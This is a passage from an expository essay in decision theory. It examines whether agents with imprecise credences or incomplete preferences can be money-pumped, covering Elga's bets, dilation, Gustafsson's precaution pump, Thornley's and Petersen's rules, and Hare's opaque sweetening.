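The agent knows in advance that both offers are coming, values money linearly, and will not change its mind about H in the meantime. An agent with an exact credence would accept at least one bet, since A has a positive expected gain at any credence below 0.6 and B at any credence above 0.4. For the imprecise agent, each bet has a positive expected gain on some of its probabilities for H and a negative one on others. If that makes each bet optional, the agent may refuse A and then refuse B, ending up with nothing when accepting both would have guaranteed it $5.

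This is not a Dutch book, because the agent loses nothing it had. But refusing both bets is a dominated strategy, and Elga holds that no perfectly rational agent would follow it. Elga admits having no further argument for this premise and asks readers to picture the case vividly.

The agent can avoid this result by betting according to the midpoint of its range, here 0.45, which leads it to accept both bets. But it would then have an exact price, $45, for a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. Elga argues that if the evidence is too vague to justify an exact credence, it would be strange for it to justify an exact price.

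### Replies to Elga

An agent could let its choices narrow its beliefs. After it refuses A, its range of credences would narrow to between 0.6 and 0.8, and it would then want B. Elga points out that, on this view, someone unsure about the weather would become confident of rain by putting on a poncho and confident of sunshine by putting on a suede jacket. This reply fails because choosing what to wear gives a person no evidence about the weather.

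Another reply is that an agent that refuses A should plan to accept B, and then do so. Elga tests this with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation, Sally has refused A and is now considering B. In a second, nobody ever offered her A. Her beliefs are the same in both, and so are the sums she could win or lose on B. Yet the planning view requires her to accept B in the first situation and lets her refuse it in the second. Elga thinks a rule against breaking plans, with no further justification, is no more plausible than a similar rule against breaking mirrors.

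The objection to planning relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that only what can still happen matters to a choice. Defenders of resolute choice deny this principle, so the case of Sally will not persuade them.

Another view is that each refusal is rational but the sequence of two refusals is not. Elga answers that Sally's refusal of B would complete an irrational sequence only if she had already refused A, so this view also treats the two situations differently. Sally also needs to know whether she may refuse B when it is offered. If she may, nothing prevents the bad sequence, and if she may not, the view becomes much like the planning view. Weatherson's rule does not help her either, because after refusing A she holds no bets, so she judges B by itself and may refuse it.

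In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong. They accept that an agent may miss out on the $5, as long as no rule requires it to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they add that Elga's reasoning would also show that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from a pair of bets.

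The seriousness of the missed gain depends on what else the agent's rule allows. Suppose the agent already holds both bets, worth a certain $5, and someone asks it to give up A for nothing and then B for nothing. For a member with credence 0.8, B alone has an expected gain of $10, so giving up A is an improvement. Once A is gone, holding nothing is better than holding B for a member with credence 0.1. If the rule allows any exchange that is an improvement for at least one member, the agent could give away the $5 it already had. Weatherson's rule would block the second exchange, since the two together lose $5 for certain, and a cautious agent would refuse the first. So an agent can accept missed gains and still avoid this loss, but only by treating what it already has differently from what it could get.

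There is also a decision rule that secures the $5. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, found that some rules for imprecise credences forbid refusing both bets, as did Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes this for the maximin rule, which ranks options by the lowest expected utility that any committee member gives them.

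The agent applies this rule to the two bets by reasoning backwards. If it has accepted A, it will accept B, because holding both guarantees $5, while holding A alone has a lowest expected gain of −$5. If it has refused A, it will also refuse B, because B alone has a lowest expected gain of −$7.50, and it will get nothing. The agent therefore accepts A, since doing so leads to $5 rather than nothing.

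A maximin agent has complete preferences because it can rank any two options by their lowest values. It escapes Elga's argument by breaking other axioms of expected utility theory. One drawback, which Elga notes, is that the rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

### How evidence can widen a range of credence

Evidence can widen an imprecise credence as well as narrow it, and philosophers call this widening dilation. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, give an example with two urns, X and Y, that hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin decides which urn someone will draw a marble from.

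If urn X has k black marbles, urn Y has 10 − k. The probability of drawing black is therefore

1/2 × k/10 + 1/2 × (10 − k)/10 = 1/2

This is true for every value of k, so all members of the committee have credence 1/2 in black. If the agent then learns that the coin picked urn X, the probability of black becomes k/10. Since k could be anything from 0 to 10, the agent's credence spreads over the whole range from 0 to 1. The same happens if it learns that the coin picked urn Y.

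Dilation can lead an agent to pay to avoid information. Suppose the agent can take a bet that wins $3 if the marble is black and loses $1 if it is white. Before the agent learns which urn the coin picked, every member of its set of probability functions gives the bet an expected gain of $1, so it would take the bet. Afterwards, the expected gain ranges from −$1 to $3, and a maximin agent would refuse. Because the agent can foresee this, it expects to gain $1 if it doesn't learn which urn was picked and nothing if it does. It would therefore pay up to 99 cents not to be told.

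An agent with exact credences would never do this. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, for an agent that maximises expected utility, free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Suppose the agent knows that urn X has eight black marbles and urn Y has two. If it learns that the coin picked X, it takes the bet, which has an expected gain of $2.20. If it learns that the coin picked Y, it declines, because the expected gain is −$0.20. Deciding after learning the urn therefore has an expected value of $1.10, compared with $1 for betting without knowing it.

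Each member of an imprecise agent's committee has exact credences, but a member may still vote against learning because the whole committee makes the later choice. Bradley and Steele imagine a member, Mrs Black, who is sure that all the black marbles are in urn X. If she controlled the later choice, she would bet after learning that the urn was X and decline after learning that it was Y, for an expected gain of $1.50. But she knows that the committee, using maximin, will decline in both cases, so she too would rather it did not learn.

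Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if every member expects some alternative to do better. Under this rule, the committee might bet or decline after learning which urn it is, so Mrs Black's expected gain from learning could be anywhere from −$0.50 to $1.50. If the committee pays a small sum to stay ignorant, her expected gain is just under $1. That falls inside the range, so neither option is clearly better. Bradley and Steele prove that their rule sometimes permits an agent to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires it. The rule also permits refusing both of Elga's bets, whereas maximin secures the $5 but can require paying to stay ignorant.

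Some philosophers object to dilation itself, whatever decision rule the agent uses. Roger White argued that if an agent knows its credence will be spread from 0 to 1 whichever urn it hears about, its credence should already be spread that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the two resulting states of belief differ even though their range is the same. In the urn example, news that the coin picked X makes Mrs Black certain of black, while news that it picked Y makes her certain of white.

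Recent work has mostly tried to make dilation look less odd. Eva and Stern's *Comparative Opinion Loss* shows that similar losses of opinion occur in a much broader class of theories, so giving up sets of probability functions may not remove them. *Time-slice Bayesianism as a potential solution to the problem of dilation* (Fischer 2025) proposes treating credences at each time as a function of the agent's total evidence and a fundamental set of prior credences. An earlier credence then has less authority over a later one, which weakens White's objection. Neither idea by itself stops a maximin agent from paying to stay ignorant.

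### A money pump that sells ignorance

In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) turn this avoidance of information into a general argument against any agent that has complete preferences but prefers bets with well-understood odds to bets with obscure ones. A maximin agent is one example.

Suppose such an agent prefers a $100 ticket on a fair coin landing heads to a $100 ticket on life existing on other planets. It also prefers a ticket on tails to a ticket on no such life existing. Suppose it can also learn whether the two "match", meaning that the coin lands heads and there is life, or it lands tails and there is none.

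If the agent learns that the two matters match, it will be indifferent between the heads ticket and the life ticket, because they pay the same. If it learns that they don't match, exactly one of the tickets will win, and since the agent's preferences are complete, it must find one at least as good as the other. If it would find the life ticket at least as good, then whatever it learns, it will no longer prefer the heads ticket, although it prefers that ticket now. If it would instead favour the heads ticket, the same reversal affects its preference for tails over no life, because the tails ticket pays exactly when the life ticket does if the two matters don't match.

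In the case where the preference for heads disappears, the agent starts with a heads ticket that carries a $1 charge. A trader offers to end the dealing at once for another dollar. If the agent declines, it will learn whether the two matters match, and the trader will then offer to exchange its ticket for a life ticket that carries no charge. The agent foresees that it would accept, because by then the charge would make its own ticket the worse of the two. But at the start it prefers the heads ticket with $2 of charges to the life ticket, assuming its dislike of obscure odds is worth more than $2. So it pays the extra dollar, though it could have kept its original ticket by turning down both offers.

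Elga and Gustafsson assume that once an agent learns something, it ignores what its tickets would have paid in the states it has ruled out. They do not assume the sure-thing principle, which many defenders of incomplete preferences reject. They also give a version of their argument for agents that don't look ahead, though an agent that commits itself to a plan could still resist.

The pump cannot start against a cautious agent whose credence in life on other planets spans the whole range from 0 to 1. The members of the agent's committee disagree about whether the heads ticket is better than the life ticket, so the agent has no preference between them for the trader to reverse. Against such agents, Elga and Gustafsson rely on Gustafsson's separate money pumps for incomplete preferences.

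## Can an agent with incomplete preferences be money-pumped?

Vague beliefs are one source of incomplete preferences, but an agent can know all the relevant facts and still be unable to compare two options. The woman choosing between a flat near her mother and a flat by the sea may know everything about the rents, neighbours and trains and still have no preference. A trader can try to exploit her by offering her flats rather than bets.

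### How a preferential gap differs from indifference

Someone who is indifferent between two ten-dollar notes will take whichever one comes with an extra cent, because any sweetening or souring, however small, ends the indifference. The tenant's preferential gap survives a $10 change in either rent, though a discount of several hundred dollars might settle her choice.

Gustafsson includes this insensitivity in his definition of a gap, because otherwise the difference between gaps and indifference would have no practical effect. An agent that follows expected utility theory would be no easier to exploit if we merely relabelled all its indifferences as gaps.

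Having a gap is also different from not having thought about a choice yet. Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options a certain way when comparing them, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum. So completeness doesn't require the tenant to have already compared every pair of flats in the city. Her preferences are incomplete because she has compared these two and still can't rank them.

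Call the flat near her mother A, the same flat with a one-off fee of $10 A−, and the flat by the sea B. The tenant prefers A to A−, but she has a gap between A and B and another between A− and B. This pattern would be impossible if her preferences were complete and transitive, because she would have to be indifferent between A and B and between B and A−, and therefore between A and A−.

If preferences aren't transitive, a small improvement can fail to settle a choice even when they are complete. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who prefers three lumps of sugar to one, but can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three. This person is indifferent between two lumps and one, and stays indifferent if the one-lump cup is replaced with the better three-lump cup. Small improvements therefore reveal incompleteness only under certain conditions of rationality. Van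 Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens derive these conditions in *Small amendment arguments* (2025), and also find that arguments from small changes need not show any problem for the possibility of rational choice.

### The single-souring pump

Suppose the tenant has the lease on A, and a trader tells her about two offers in advance. She may first swap A for B at no cost. If she refuses, she keeps A and the trading ends. If she accepts, the trader will then offer her A− in exchange for B.

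She has no preference between A and B, so she may accept the first offer. She has no preference between B and A− either, so she may accept the second. She would then be back in her original flat and $10 poorer, although she could have kept it for free. Gustafsson calls this example the Single-Souring Money Pump and credits it to the philosopher Ruth Chang, who published it in 1997.

A money pump is forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. It is non-forcing if rationality always permits the agent to go along but doesn't always require it. The Upfront Money Pump against the academic with circular preferences is forcing, because at each offer she strictly prefers what she would get by accepting. Chang's pump is non-forcing, because the tenant could refuse either offer without acting against any preference. If she tossed a fair coin each time, she would lose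 the $10 only one time in four.

Gustafsson grants that a non-forcing pump is a poor way to make money. The tenant might keep B at the second offer, leaving the trader with a different flat and perhaps no gain. But she can still pay $10 for nothing without making a choice that her preferences rule out. Elga's two bets raised the same difficulty for imprecise credences.

### Which choice was the mistake?

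According to Gustafsson's Principle of Rational Decomposition, if an agent's beliefs and preferences are rational but its sequence of choices is irrational, at least one of those choices must be irrational. People choose at particular moments, so a rule against a whole sequence can't guide them unless it rules out some choice within it. If the tenant's preferences are rational, she must therefore have chosen irrationally either when she took B or when she took A−.

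The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz proposes a counterexample. Suppose the tenant is undecided between two complete rankings, one that puts B above A and A above A−, and another that puts A above A− and A− above B. The first ranking supports swapping A for B, and the second supports swapping B for A−, but both put A above A−. Each swap therefore seems permissible, but making both does not. Gustafsson replies that, in the example as stated, the tenant considers each offer as if it were the only one. Rabinowicz suggested changing the example so that she looks ahead but wrongly expects to keep B. Gustafsson answers that the irrationality of the sequence would still not guide her away from the loss at any moment.

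He puts the mistake at the first offer. When the tenant chooses between B and A−, A is no longer available and she doesn't prefer B to A−, so by decision-tree separability taking A− is not irrational. Looking back, she would also regret the first swap and not the second, because in the first she gave up A, which she prefers to the A− she ended up with.

But she might swap A for B and then keep B, in which case it is hard to see what she did wrong. Gustafsson answers that the rationality of a choice can depend on what a person expects to do later, but not on what she actually does. So if swapping A for B is irrational when she then takes A−, it is also irrational when she keeps B. In 2016 he argued that the swap is permissible if she then keeps B, but he now rejects that view.

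This reasoning leads to a precaution principle, which says that the tenant should not give up an option if she would then face a choice between a soured version of it and something she doesn't prefer to the soured version. Gustafsson also defends a broader rule on the grounds that, for the tenant, going on to the second offer has a possible downside and no possible upside. Under either principle, she should keep A, so Chang's pump never starts.

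Precaution doesn't help in a variant that Gustafsson takes from the economist Peter Hammond. Let B− be the flat by the sea with a $10 fee. The tenant's first choice leads either to a choice between A− and B or to a choice between A and B−. Either way, she may end up paying for a flat she could have had for free. But this pump is also non-forcing, since she can always take the flat without a fee.

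### The Precaution Money Pump

Gustafsson then designed a pump that exploits the precaution. It uses one more souring, A−−, the flat near the tenant's mother plus a $20 fee, and assumes that her gaps remain despite all these fees. She starts with A, and the trader announces four offers. If she accepts any of them, the dealing ends.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− (keeps A but pays $10) | Goes to offer 2 |
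| 2 | A−− (keeps A but pays $20) | Goes to offer 3 |
| 3 | B | Goes to offer 4 |
| 4 | B− (moves to B and pays $10) | Keeps A for free |

She works out what to do by backward induction, starting with the last offer:

- **Offer 4** is a choice between B− and A. She has a gap between them, so she might take either.
- **Offer 3** is a choice between taking B now and going on to offer 4. If she goes on, she might end up with B−, which is worse than B, and she can't get anything she prefers to B. The precaution principle tells her to take B.
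- **Offer 2** is therefore a choice between A−− and B. She has a gap between these too, so she might take either.
- **Offer 1** is a choice between A− and going on. If she goes on, she might end up with A−−, which is worse than A−, or with B, which she doesn't prefer to A−. The precaution principle tells her to take A−.

So the tenant pays $10 at the first offer, although she could have kept A for free by refusing all four.

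This argument seems to assume that the tenant would still choose rationally, and trust herself to do so, after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson shows that it doesn't need this assumption. Suppose she could reach all four offers without choosing irrationally. Precaution would then make it irrational to refuse offer 3, so she couldn't reach offer 4 without choosing irrationally, which contradicts the supposition. Now suppose she could reach the first three. She would take B at offer 3 and might accept or refuse offer 2, so precaution would make it irrational to refuse offer 1, which again contradicts the supposition. Finally, suppose she could reach only the first two. Refusing offer 2 would be irrational, so she would accept it and pay $20. Offer 1 would then be a choice between paying $10 and paying $20, so she should pay the $10. Refusing offer 1 is therefore irrational in every case.

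The loss can also be much larger than $10. If small differences in money don't close the gaps in the tenant's preferences, a trader can add earlier rounds to the scheme. The tenant then starts by choosing between paying a large sum to end the dealing and facing a long series of offers with gradually smaller payments.

In the Upfront Money Pump, the academic can't keep her original contract at the last offer without acting against her preference for another one. But the tenant in the Precaution Money Pump never receives an offer that she prefers to A, so she could refuse all four without acting against any preference. She pays because she follows the precaution principle, which requires her to guard against her own later choices. The pump is therefore forcing only if rationality requires her to follow that principle.

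### What the pump assumes

The definition of a gap guarantees only that the gap remains when one of the two options is made slightly worse. The pump needs it to remain whichever option is made worse, so Gustafsson assumes that if a gap remains after some slight worsening of one option, it also remains after some slight worsening of the other. He argues that a gap reflects some perplexity about how the options compare, and that this perplexity should be symmetric. A gap between existing and never existing may be an exception, since it is unclear how anything could make never existing slightly worse. He sets this case aside because never existing could not result from any choice the agent faces.

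Without this symmetry, the pump would fail. Suppose the tenant's gap survives a fee on the flat near her mother, but any fee on the flat by the sea makes her prefer A. She would then keep A at offer 4, so she could refuse B at offer 3 without risking B−. At offer 1 she would see that refusing leads to A or B, while paying $10 gets her only A−, so she would refuse and pay nothing.

The precaution principle is more doubtful, and Gustafsson derives it from four other claims. One is that the sequence that ends in A− is irrational. The others are the Principle of Rational Decomposition, decision-tree separability, and the claim that a choice's rationality doesn't depend on what the agent actually does later.

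The principle also applies to people who know that they will choose well. Suppose the tenant always settles such choices by taking the flat with no fee. If she is certain that she would keep B at the second offer in Chang's pump, she seems to have no reason to avoid swapping A for B. Gustafsson replies that his argument doesn't depend on what she believes. The argument would fail if it were irrational for her to depart from her tie-breaking rule at the second offer. But that claim contradicts decision-tree separability, since the rule would then forbid A− because of an option that is no longer available.

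This reply shows how much depends on separability. A possible downside is a persuasive reason for precaution when someone is unsure what she will do, but much less so when she knows that she will avoid it. Then the case for precaution rests on the claim that taking A− would be permissible even though she won't take it.

### Thornley's policy

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes that an agent with incomplete preferences should never choose an option if it has already turned down one it strictly prefers. Under this policy, the tenant in Chang's pump may swap A for B, but she can't then take A−, because she turned down A and prefers it to A−. In Hammond's variant, she chooses B if she gave up A at her first choice, and A if she gave up B.

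The policy also changes the Precaution Money Pump. By offer 4 the tenant has turned down B, so she refuses B− and keeps A. At offer 3 she may take B, or refuse it and keep A. At offer 2 she won't take A−−, because she has already turned down A−. Refusing offer 1 therefore leads to either A or B.

The policy allows her to pay $10 at offer 1, since she hasn't turned anything down yet. But now nothing she could get by refusing is worse than A−, and one possible result, A, is better. The same cautious reasoning that led her to pay before therefore leads her to refuse.

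Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences. Suppose the tenant has turned down A and must choose between two other flats, C and D. The policy rules out C because she prefers A to C. This could make her act against her preferences only if she prefers C to D. But then she also prefers A to D, so turning down A could only have led to something worse than A, and she would have foreseen this and kept A. The policy therefore only settles choices that her preferences leave open. Thornley says the proof extends easily to longer series of choices.

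One of the argument's three conditions is that strict preference must be transitive, which rules out the academic's circular preferences. If she turned down contract A and then had to choose between B and C, the policy would forbid B because she prefers A to B, even though she prefers B to C.

The agent must also know what offers are coming. Suppose the tenant swaps A for B, expecting no more offers, and a flood then makes B uninhabitable. The trader offers her either A− or a damp bedsit. She prefers A to both, so the policy would forbid both, even though she has to live somewhere. An agent that can be surprised therefore needs a version of the policy with exceptions. Thornley gives losses in such cases less weight, because they may result from the agent's ignorance rather than its preferences.

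Finally, the agent must be able to use backward induction. Otherwise it could turn down A without realising that everything it could get afterwards was worse.

### Petersen's proof

In 2019 John Wentworth described an agent that prefers anchovy to mushroom pizza when it has anchovy, and mushroom to anchovy when it has mushroom. The agent never trades one for the other, and Wentworth thought it need not follow a dominated strategy. Four years later he changed his mind, and in *Why Not Subagents?* he and Lorell concluded that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy.

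An agent that keeps what it has whenever it has no preference between its options can end up with something worse than it could have had. Suppose it has an anchovy pizza and can swap it for a mushroom pizza, which it can then swap for an anchovy pizza with extra cheese. It prefers anchovy with extra cheese to plain anchovy, but has no preference between mushroom and either of them. It foresees that it would keep the mushroom pizza if it made the first swap, so it stays with plain anchovy, even though two swaps would have got it the extra cheese.

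Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) denies that incomplete preferences must lead to results like this. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it also avoids losses and missed gains that its preferences merely permit. An agent that is both is invulnerable. By these definitions, the Precaution Money Pump doesn't show that the tenant is exploitable, since none of her preferences compels her to pay.

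Forcing pumps are easy to avoid. Petersen assumes only that an agent's preferences contain no cycle in which it likes each option at least as much as the next and strictly prefers at least one to the next. This condition, which the economist Kotaro Suzumura developed, is weaker than transitivity. A trader would have to lead the agent around such a cycle to compel a sure loss, so even an agent that never looks ahead is safe from forcing pumps when it faces no uncertainty.

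Opportunism requires more than this, because Chang's pump can still exploit an agent that considers each offer separately. Petersen therefore proposes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent first discards any available plan that is worse than another available plan. It also discards any plan if it is indifferent between that plan and a discarded one. It then rejects any remaining plan that is worse than one available earlier, and it may follow any of the rest.

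In the Precaution Money Pump, the tenant's plans can end in A, A−, A−−, B or B−. The rule discards A− and A−− because A is better, and B− because B is better, so she must refuse the first two offers and then end up with either A or B for free. This part of the rule applies to the outcomes she can still reach, so it directly forbids paying at offer 1, unlike Thornley's policy. The rule's second part blocks Chang's pump. Once the tenant has B, neither B nor A− is worse than the other, but A− was worse than A when A was still available.

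The rule also recovers the missed gain in the pizza example. Keeping the plain anchovy pizza is worse than the plan that ends with extra cheese on it, so the agent swaps it for the mushroom pizza. The agent may then keep the mushroom pizza or take the anchovy pizza with extra cheese, and neither is worse than the pizza it started with.

Petersen proves that the rule makes an agent invulnerable to money pumps under several accounts of how agents plan. A naive agent, for example, picks a plan that looks acceptable now without checking whether it will follow through. If it uses this rule, any plan it finds acceptable at the start stays acceptable as it proceeds, and it never adopts a plan later that it would have rejected at the start. This also holds under uncertainty, provided the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

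A sophisticated agent uses backward induction instead. When it can't tell which of several options it would take later, it considers each possibility separately and compares the results. Petersen shows that such an agent can still incur losses or miss gains if it uses only the first part of the rule, but not if it uses both parts. For sophisticated agents, the result also covers cases where an event's probability depends on the agent's later plans, such as when someone predicts its choice and acts on the prediction.

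The proofs assume that the agent has exact credences, so they cover the tenant but not Elga's agent, whose preference gaps come from imprecise beliefs. They also don't settle the separate worry that an agent following such a rule might come to behave as if its preferences were complete.

### Is a past refusal a sunk cost?

Both Thornley's policy and the second part of Petersen's rule take account of options that are no longer available. Gustafsson objects that by the time the tenant chooses between B and A−, her earlier chance to keep A is a sunk cost. The objection resembles Elga's point about Sally. Thornley's policy forbids the tenant to swap B for A−, but it would allow someone with the same preferences to make that swap if she had been given B from the start.

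Thornley's policy is less harmful to the agent than the usual sunk-cost fallacy. Someone who sits through a dull film because she has paid for the ticket does something she would rather not do. The tenant who refuses A− because she once had A doesn't act against her preferences, since she has no preference between A− and B.

But this doesn't explain why it would be irrational for her to take A−. The economist Mark Machina argued that taking account of past choices need not involve the sunk-cost fallacy. Gustafsson replies that Machina shows only that earlier choices can change the value of a person's current options. It doesn't follow that the value of those options depends on what she could have chosen but didn't.

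Gustafsson also considers a reason for the tenant to take her earlier choice into account. If she assumes that giving up A was rational, she must take B, because taking A− would make that choice a mistake. He answers that she has no reason to care, at the second offer, whether her earlier choice was rational. Assuming that other players have acted rationally can help someone predict what they will do next, but the tenant is making her last choice and has nothing left to predict.

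The dispute therefore depends on whether a policy can make it irrational to take an option that the agent's preferences allow. Gustafsson calls the view that it can the Conservative Approach, and classes it as a form of resolute choice. It is more modest than forms that require an agent to carry out a plan against its present preferences. If the Conservative Approach is right, the tenant can rule out A− and B− when she reasons backwards, and the Precaution Money Pump fails. If it is wrong, taking them remains permissible, and Gustafsson's other premises require her to pay $10 at the first offer.

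Even then, a tenant who reliably follows the policy wouldn't lose the $10, because she would refuse the first offer and end up with A or B. Gustafsson could say that she was irrational to refuse, but not that she lost anything. His argument therefore better supports the claim that rationality requires complete preferences than the prediction that agents without them will lose money.

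## What does it cost to leave preferences incomplete?

An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid paying for nothing if it never takes an option worse than one it has already turned down. But this policy requires the agent to remember the options it has turned down, and makes its choices depend on offers that have expired.

### Choices that depend on the past

Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, describe a cycle of trades that can lose an agent money. Suppose the tenant has A, the flat near her mother, and swaps it for B, the flat by the sea. She then pays ten cents to swap B for B+, which is B with a small improvement, and swaps B+ for A. Her preferences allow all three trades, because she prefers B+ to B and has no preference between A and either of them. She has A again and ten cents less, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

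Thornley's policy stops her before she completes the first cycle of trades. Once she has paid the ten cents, she can return only to A minus ten cents, which is worse than the A she gave up, so she keeps B+. To follow the policy, she must remember that she once had A and how much she has spent since. If she forgets, she can go through the cycle again. An agent with complete and transitive preferences doesn't need to remember its past trades, because each trade it accepts leaves it with something at least as good as what it gave up.

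Suppose two women with the same preferences both live in flat B, and both are offered A−, which is A with a $10 fee. Under the policy, only the one who once gave up A must refuse. A friend who knew all their preferences and current options couldn't advise them without also knowing what each had turned down. This matters little to these women, because neither has a preference between the two flats. It would be a bigger nuisance for a company, whose staff would need a record of every deal their predecessors had declined.

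### Does the agent end up with complete preferences anyway?

Once the tenant has given up A for B, the policy stops her from ever taking A− instead of B, so to an observer she would appear to prefer B to A−. Each offer she turns down settles more of her later choices, so it seems that she will gradually come to act like someone with complete preferences. If so, the policy would protect her only by making her stop acting on incomplete preferences.

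Thornley accepts that this can happen, but only after an agent has turned down a wide enough range of options. Giving up A settles the choice between B and A− but leaves open the choice between B and A. To settle that choice, the tenant would have to turn down something better than A or better than B, such as A with a discount. She will choose as if her preferences were complete only when, for every pair of options with a gap between them, she has turned down something she prefers to one of the pair. This might take a very long time, or never happen.

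Until then, an observer can find her gaps by comparing several choices. Suppose she picks A when she could have had B, and then accepts B in exchange for A. She evidently doesn't strictly prefer either. The observer now offers her A with a dollar off the rent in exchange for B. If she were indifferent between the flats, she would accept for the sake of the dollar. If she refuses, she has a gap. The policy allows all of these choices. The observer must know that she wants the dollar, because we can interpret any behaviour as maximising some utility function if we know nothing about what the agent wants.

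Experiments on people use a similar idea. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) identified which choices under uncertainty are consistent with broad classes of complete preferences. When participants' choices departed from expected utility theory, even flexible models of complete preferences often couldn't explain them.

A critic can answer that these gaps appear only across separate decisions. Under Petersen's rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, an agent discards the plans that are worse than others and follows any of the rest. Whichever plan it follows, some agent with complete preferences would have followed the same plan. So if an agent planned its whole life as a single decision, it would begin by settling every gap that mattered. Thornley's reply works best for agents that make many unconnected choices, as people do.

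### Hare's two boxes

Preferential gaps also cause trouble in a single choice, where the agent has no past choices to remember. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) introduced a puzzle called opaque sweetening. Suppose a landlord has leases to two flats and tosses a fair coin to decide which lease goes in which of two closed boxes. The landlord also puts a dollar in the right-hand box. The tenant may take one box, but she doesn't see how the coin lands.

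| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | A | B |
| Right box | B + $1 | A + $1 |

Each box gives her a half chance of either flat, and the right box also gives her a dollar, so it seems she should take the right box. But if the coin landed heads, she is choosing between A and B plus a dollar, and if it landed tails, she is choosing between B and A plus a dollar. She has no preference in either case.

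Hare thought there were powerful arguments on both sides but leaned towards the view that the tenant must take the right box. She knows that the dollar favours the right box, and she knows of nothing that favours the left. Hare also compares the puzzle with a simpler case in which a coin toss puts either A or B in a single box, and the tenant can take the box with or without a dollar. She obviously has to take the dollar, yet her options have the same possible results, with the same probabilities, as in the two-box case.

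Hare therefore proposes a rule called prospectism. It allows an option only if there is some way of completing the agent's preferences on which that option has the highest expected utility. Every way of completing the tenant's preferences must still rank each flat with a dollar above the same flat without one, so

½ u(A + $1) + ½ u(B + $1) > ½ u(A) + ½ u(B)

and the rule forbids the left box.

Bales and colleagues hold that she may take either box. Under a principle they call Competitiveness, an agent may always choose an option that turns out no worse than the alternatives in any state, and both boxes meet that condition. The single box is different because, whichever flat is inside, the tenant prefers that flat with the dollar.

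They also reject the argument that only the dollar gives her a reason to choose. Suppose a charity puts a voucher for a suit shop in one box and a voucher for a casual clothes shop in the other, then adds a dollar to the right box. If a fair coin lands heads, the suit voucher goes in the right box and the charity also puts a suit in each box. If it lands tails, the casual voucher goes in the right box and there are no suits. The recipient would much prefer a suit together with the casual voucher to anything else on offer. Only the left box can contain both, so he should take it. But if he considers the possible contents separately, each box has the same chance of containing a suit and the same chance of containing either voucher, so he would wrongly choose the right box for its extra dollar.

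This example undermines Hare's argument about reasons but not prospectism. In the charity's version, the left box offers a half chance of the best result, which the right box can't match, so prospectism doesn't require choosing the right box.

### What each verdict gives up

If the tenant must take the right box, she must sometimes pay for something she knows she won't prefer. Suppose she holds the left box and can swap it for the right one for 99 cents. The swap leaves her with the same chances of each flat and one extra cent, so she has to make it. Yet she is certain that if she looked inside both boxes, she would have no preference between them. It seems reasonable for her to defer to what she would think if she knew everything and keep the left box.

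Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that people can't always defer to their better-informed selves in this way. Suppose someone can choose between two gambles on a coin toss. Both give the same prize, but one adds a bonus if the coin lands heads and the other adds it if the coin lands tails. This person should be indifferent between the gambles now, even though they will certainly not be indifferent after seeing the coin.

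Francis and Gustafsson defend stochastic dominance, as *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) did before them. According to this principle, an agent should prefer one gamble to another if the first is at least as likely to reach each level of outcome and more likely to reach some. For example, a gamble that pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails is better than one that pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails, even though it pays less on tails, because it shouldn't matter which side of the coin goes with which payment.

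The left box and the right box without its dollar differ only in which side of the coin goes with which flat. However the coin lands, the right box is better with its dollar than without it. So if the tenant were indifferent between the left box and the right box without its dollar, transitivity would require her to prefer the right box with its dollar to the left box. Someone who allows her to choose the left box therefore has to deny that she must be indifferent between the two options that differ only in how the flats are assigned to the sides of the coin.

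Francis and Gustafsson argue that she has to be indifferent between them. Their argument starts from easier comparisons. If someone will get an apple or poison depending on a fair coin, it shouldn't matter to them which side brings the apple. The same is true of an orange and poison. Now consider four gambles over three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
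| Gamble 2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| Gamble 3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| Gamble 4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only in that the poison has swapped places with a piece of fruit. By the sure-thing principle, the agent can ignore the state that stays the same, so it is indifferent between each gamble and the next. By transitivity, it is indifferent between gamble 1 and gamble 4. Both give poison in state 3, so the agent can ignore that state too. It must then be indifferent between getting an apple in state 1 with an orange in state 2 and getting the reverse, even if it can't compare apples with oranges. The same reasoning applies to the two flats, with something worse than either in place of the poison.

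To keep the left box permissible, one has to reject transitivity, the sure-thing principle or the easy comparisons with poison. Leaving preferences incomplete doesn't by itself require rejecting any of these. According to *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), the dominant way to represent incomplete preferences is with a set of utility functions, each of which values a gamble at its expected utility. An agent that prefers one gamble to another whenever all of its utility functions do satisfies both principles and makes the easy comparisons, so it must take the right box.

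People who allow the left box can't extend their view by requiring the agent to choose an option that is never worse than another and is sometimes better. Bales and colleagues find this requirement plausible, but Francis and Gustafsson show that it leads to circular preferences. Let A+ be an improved version of A, and suppose the agent has a gap between B and each of them.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
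|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble X | A+ | B | A |
| Gamble Y | A | A+ | B |
| Gamble Z | B | A | A+ |

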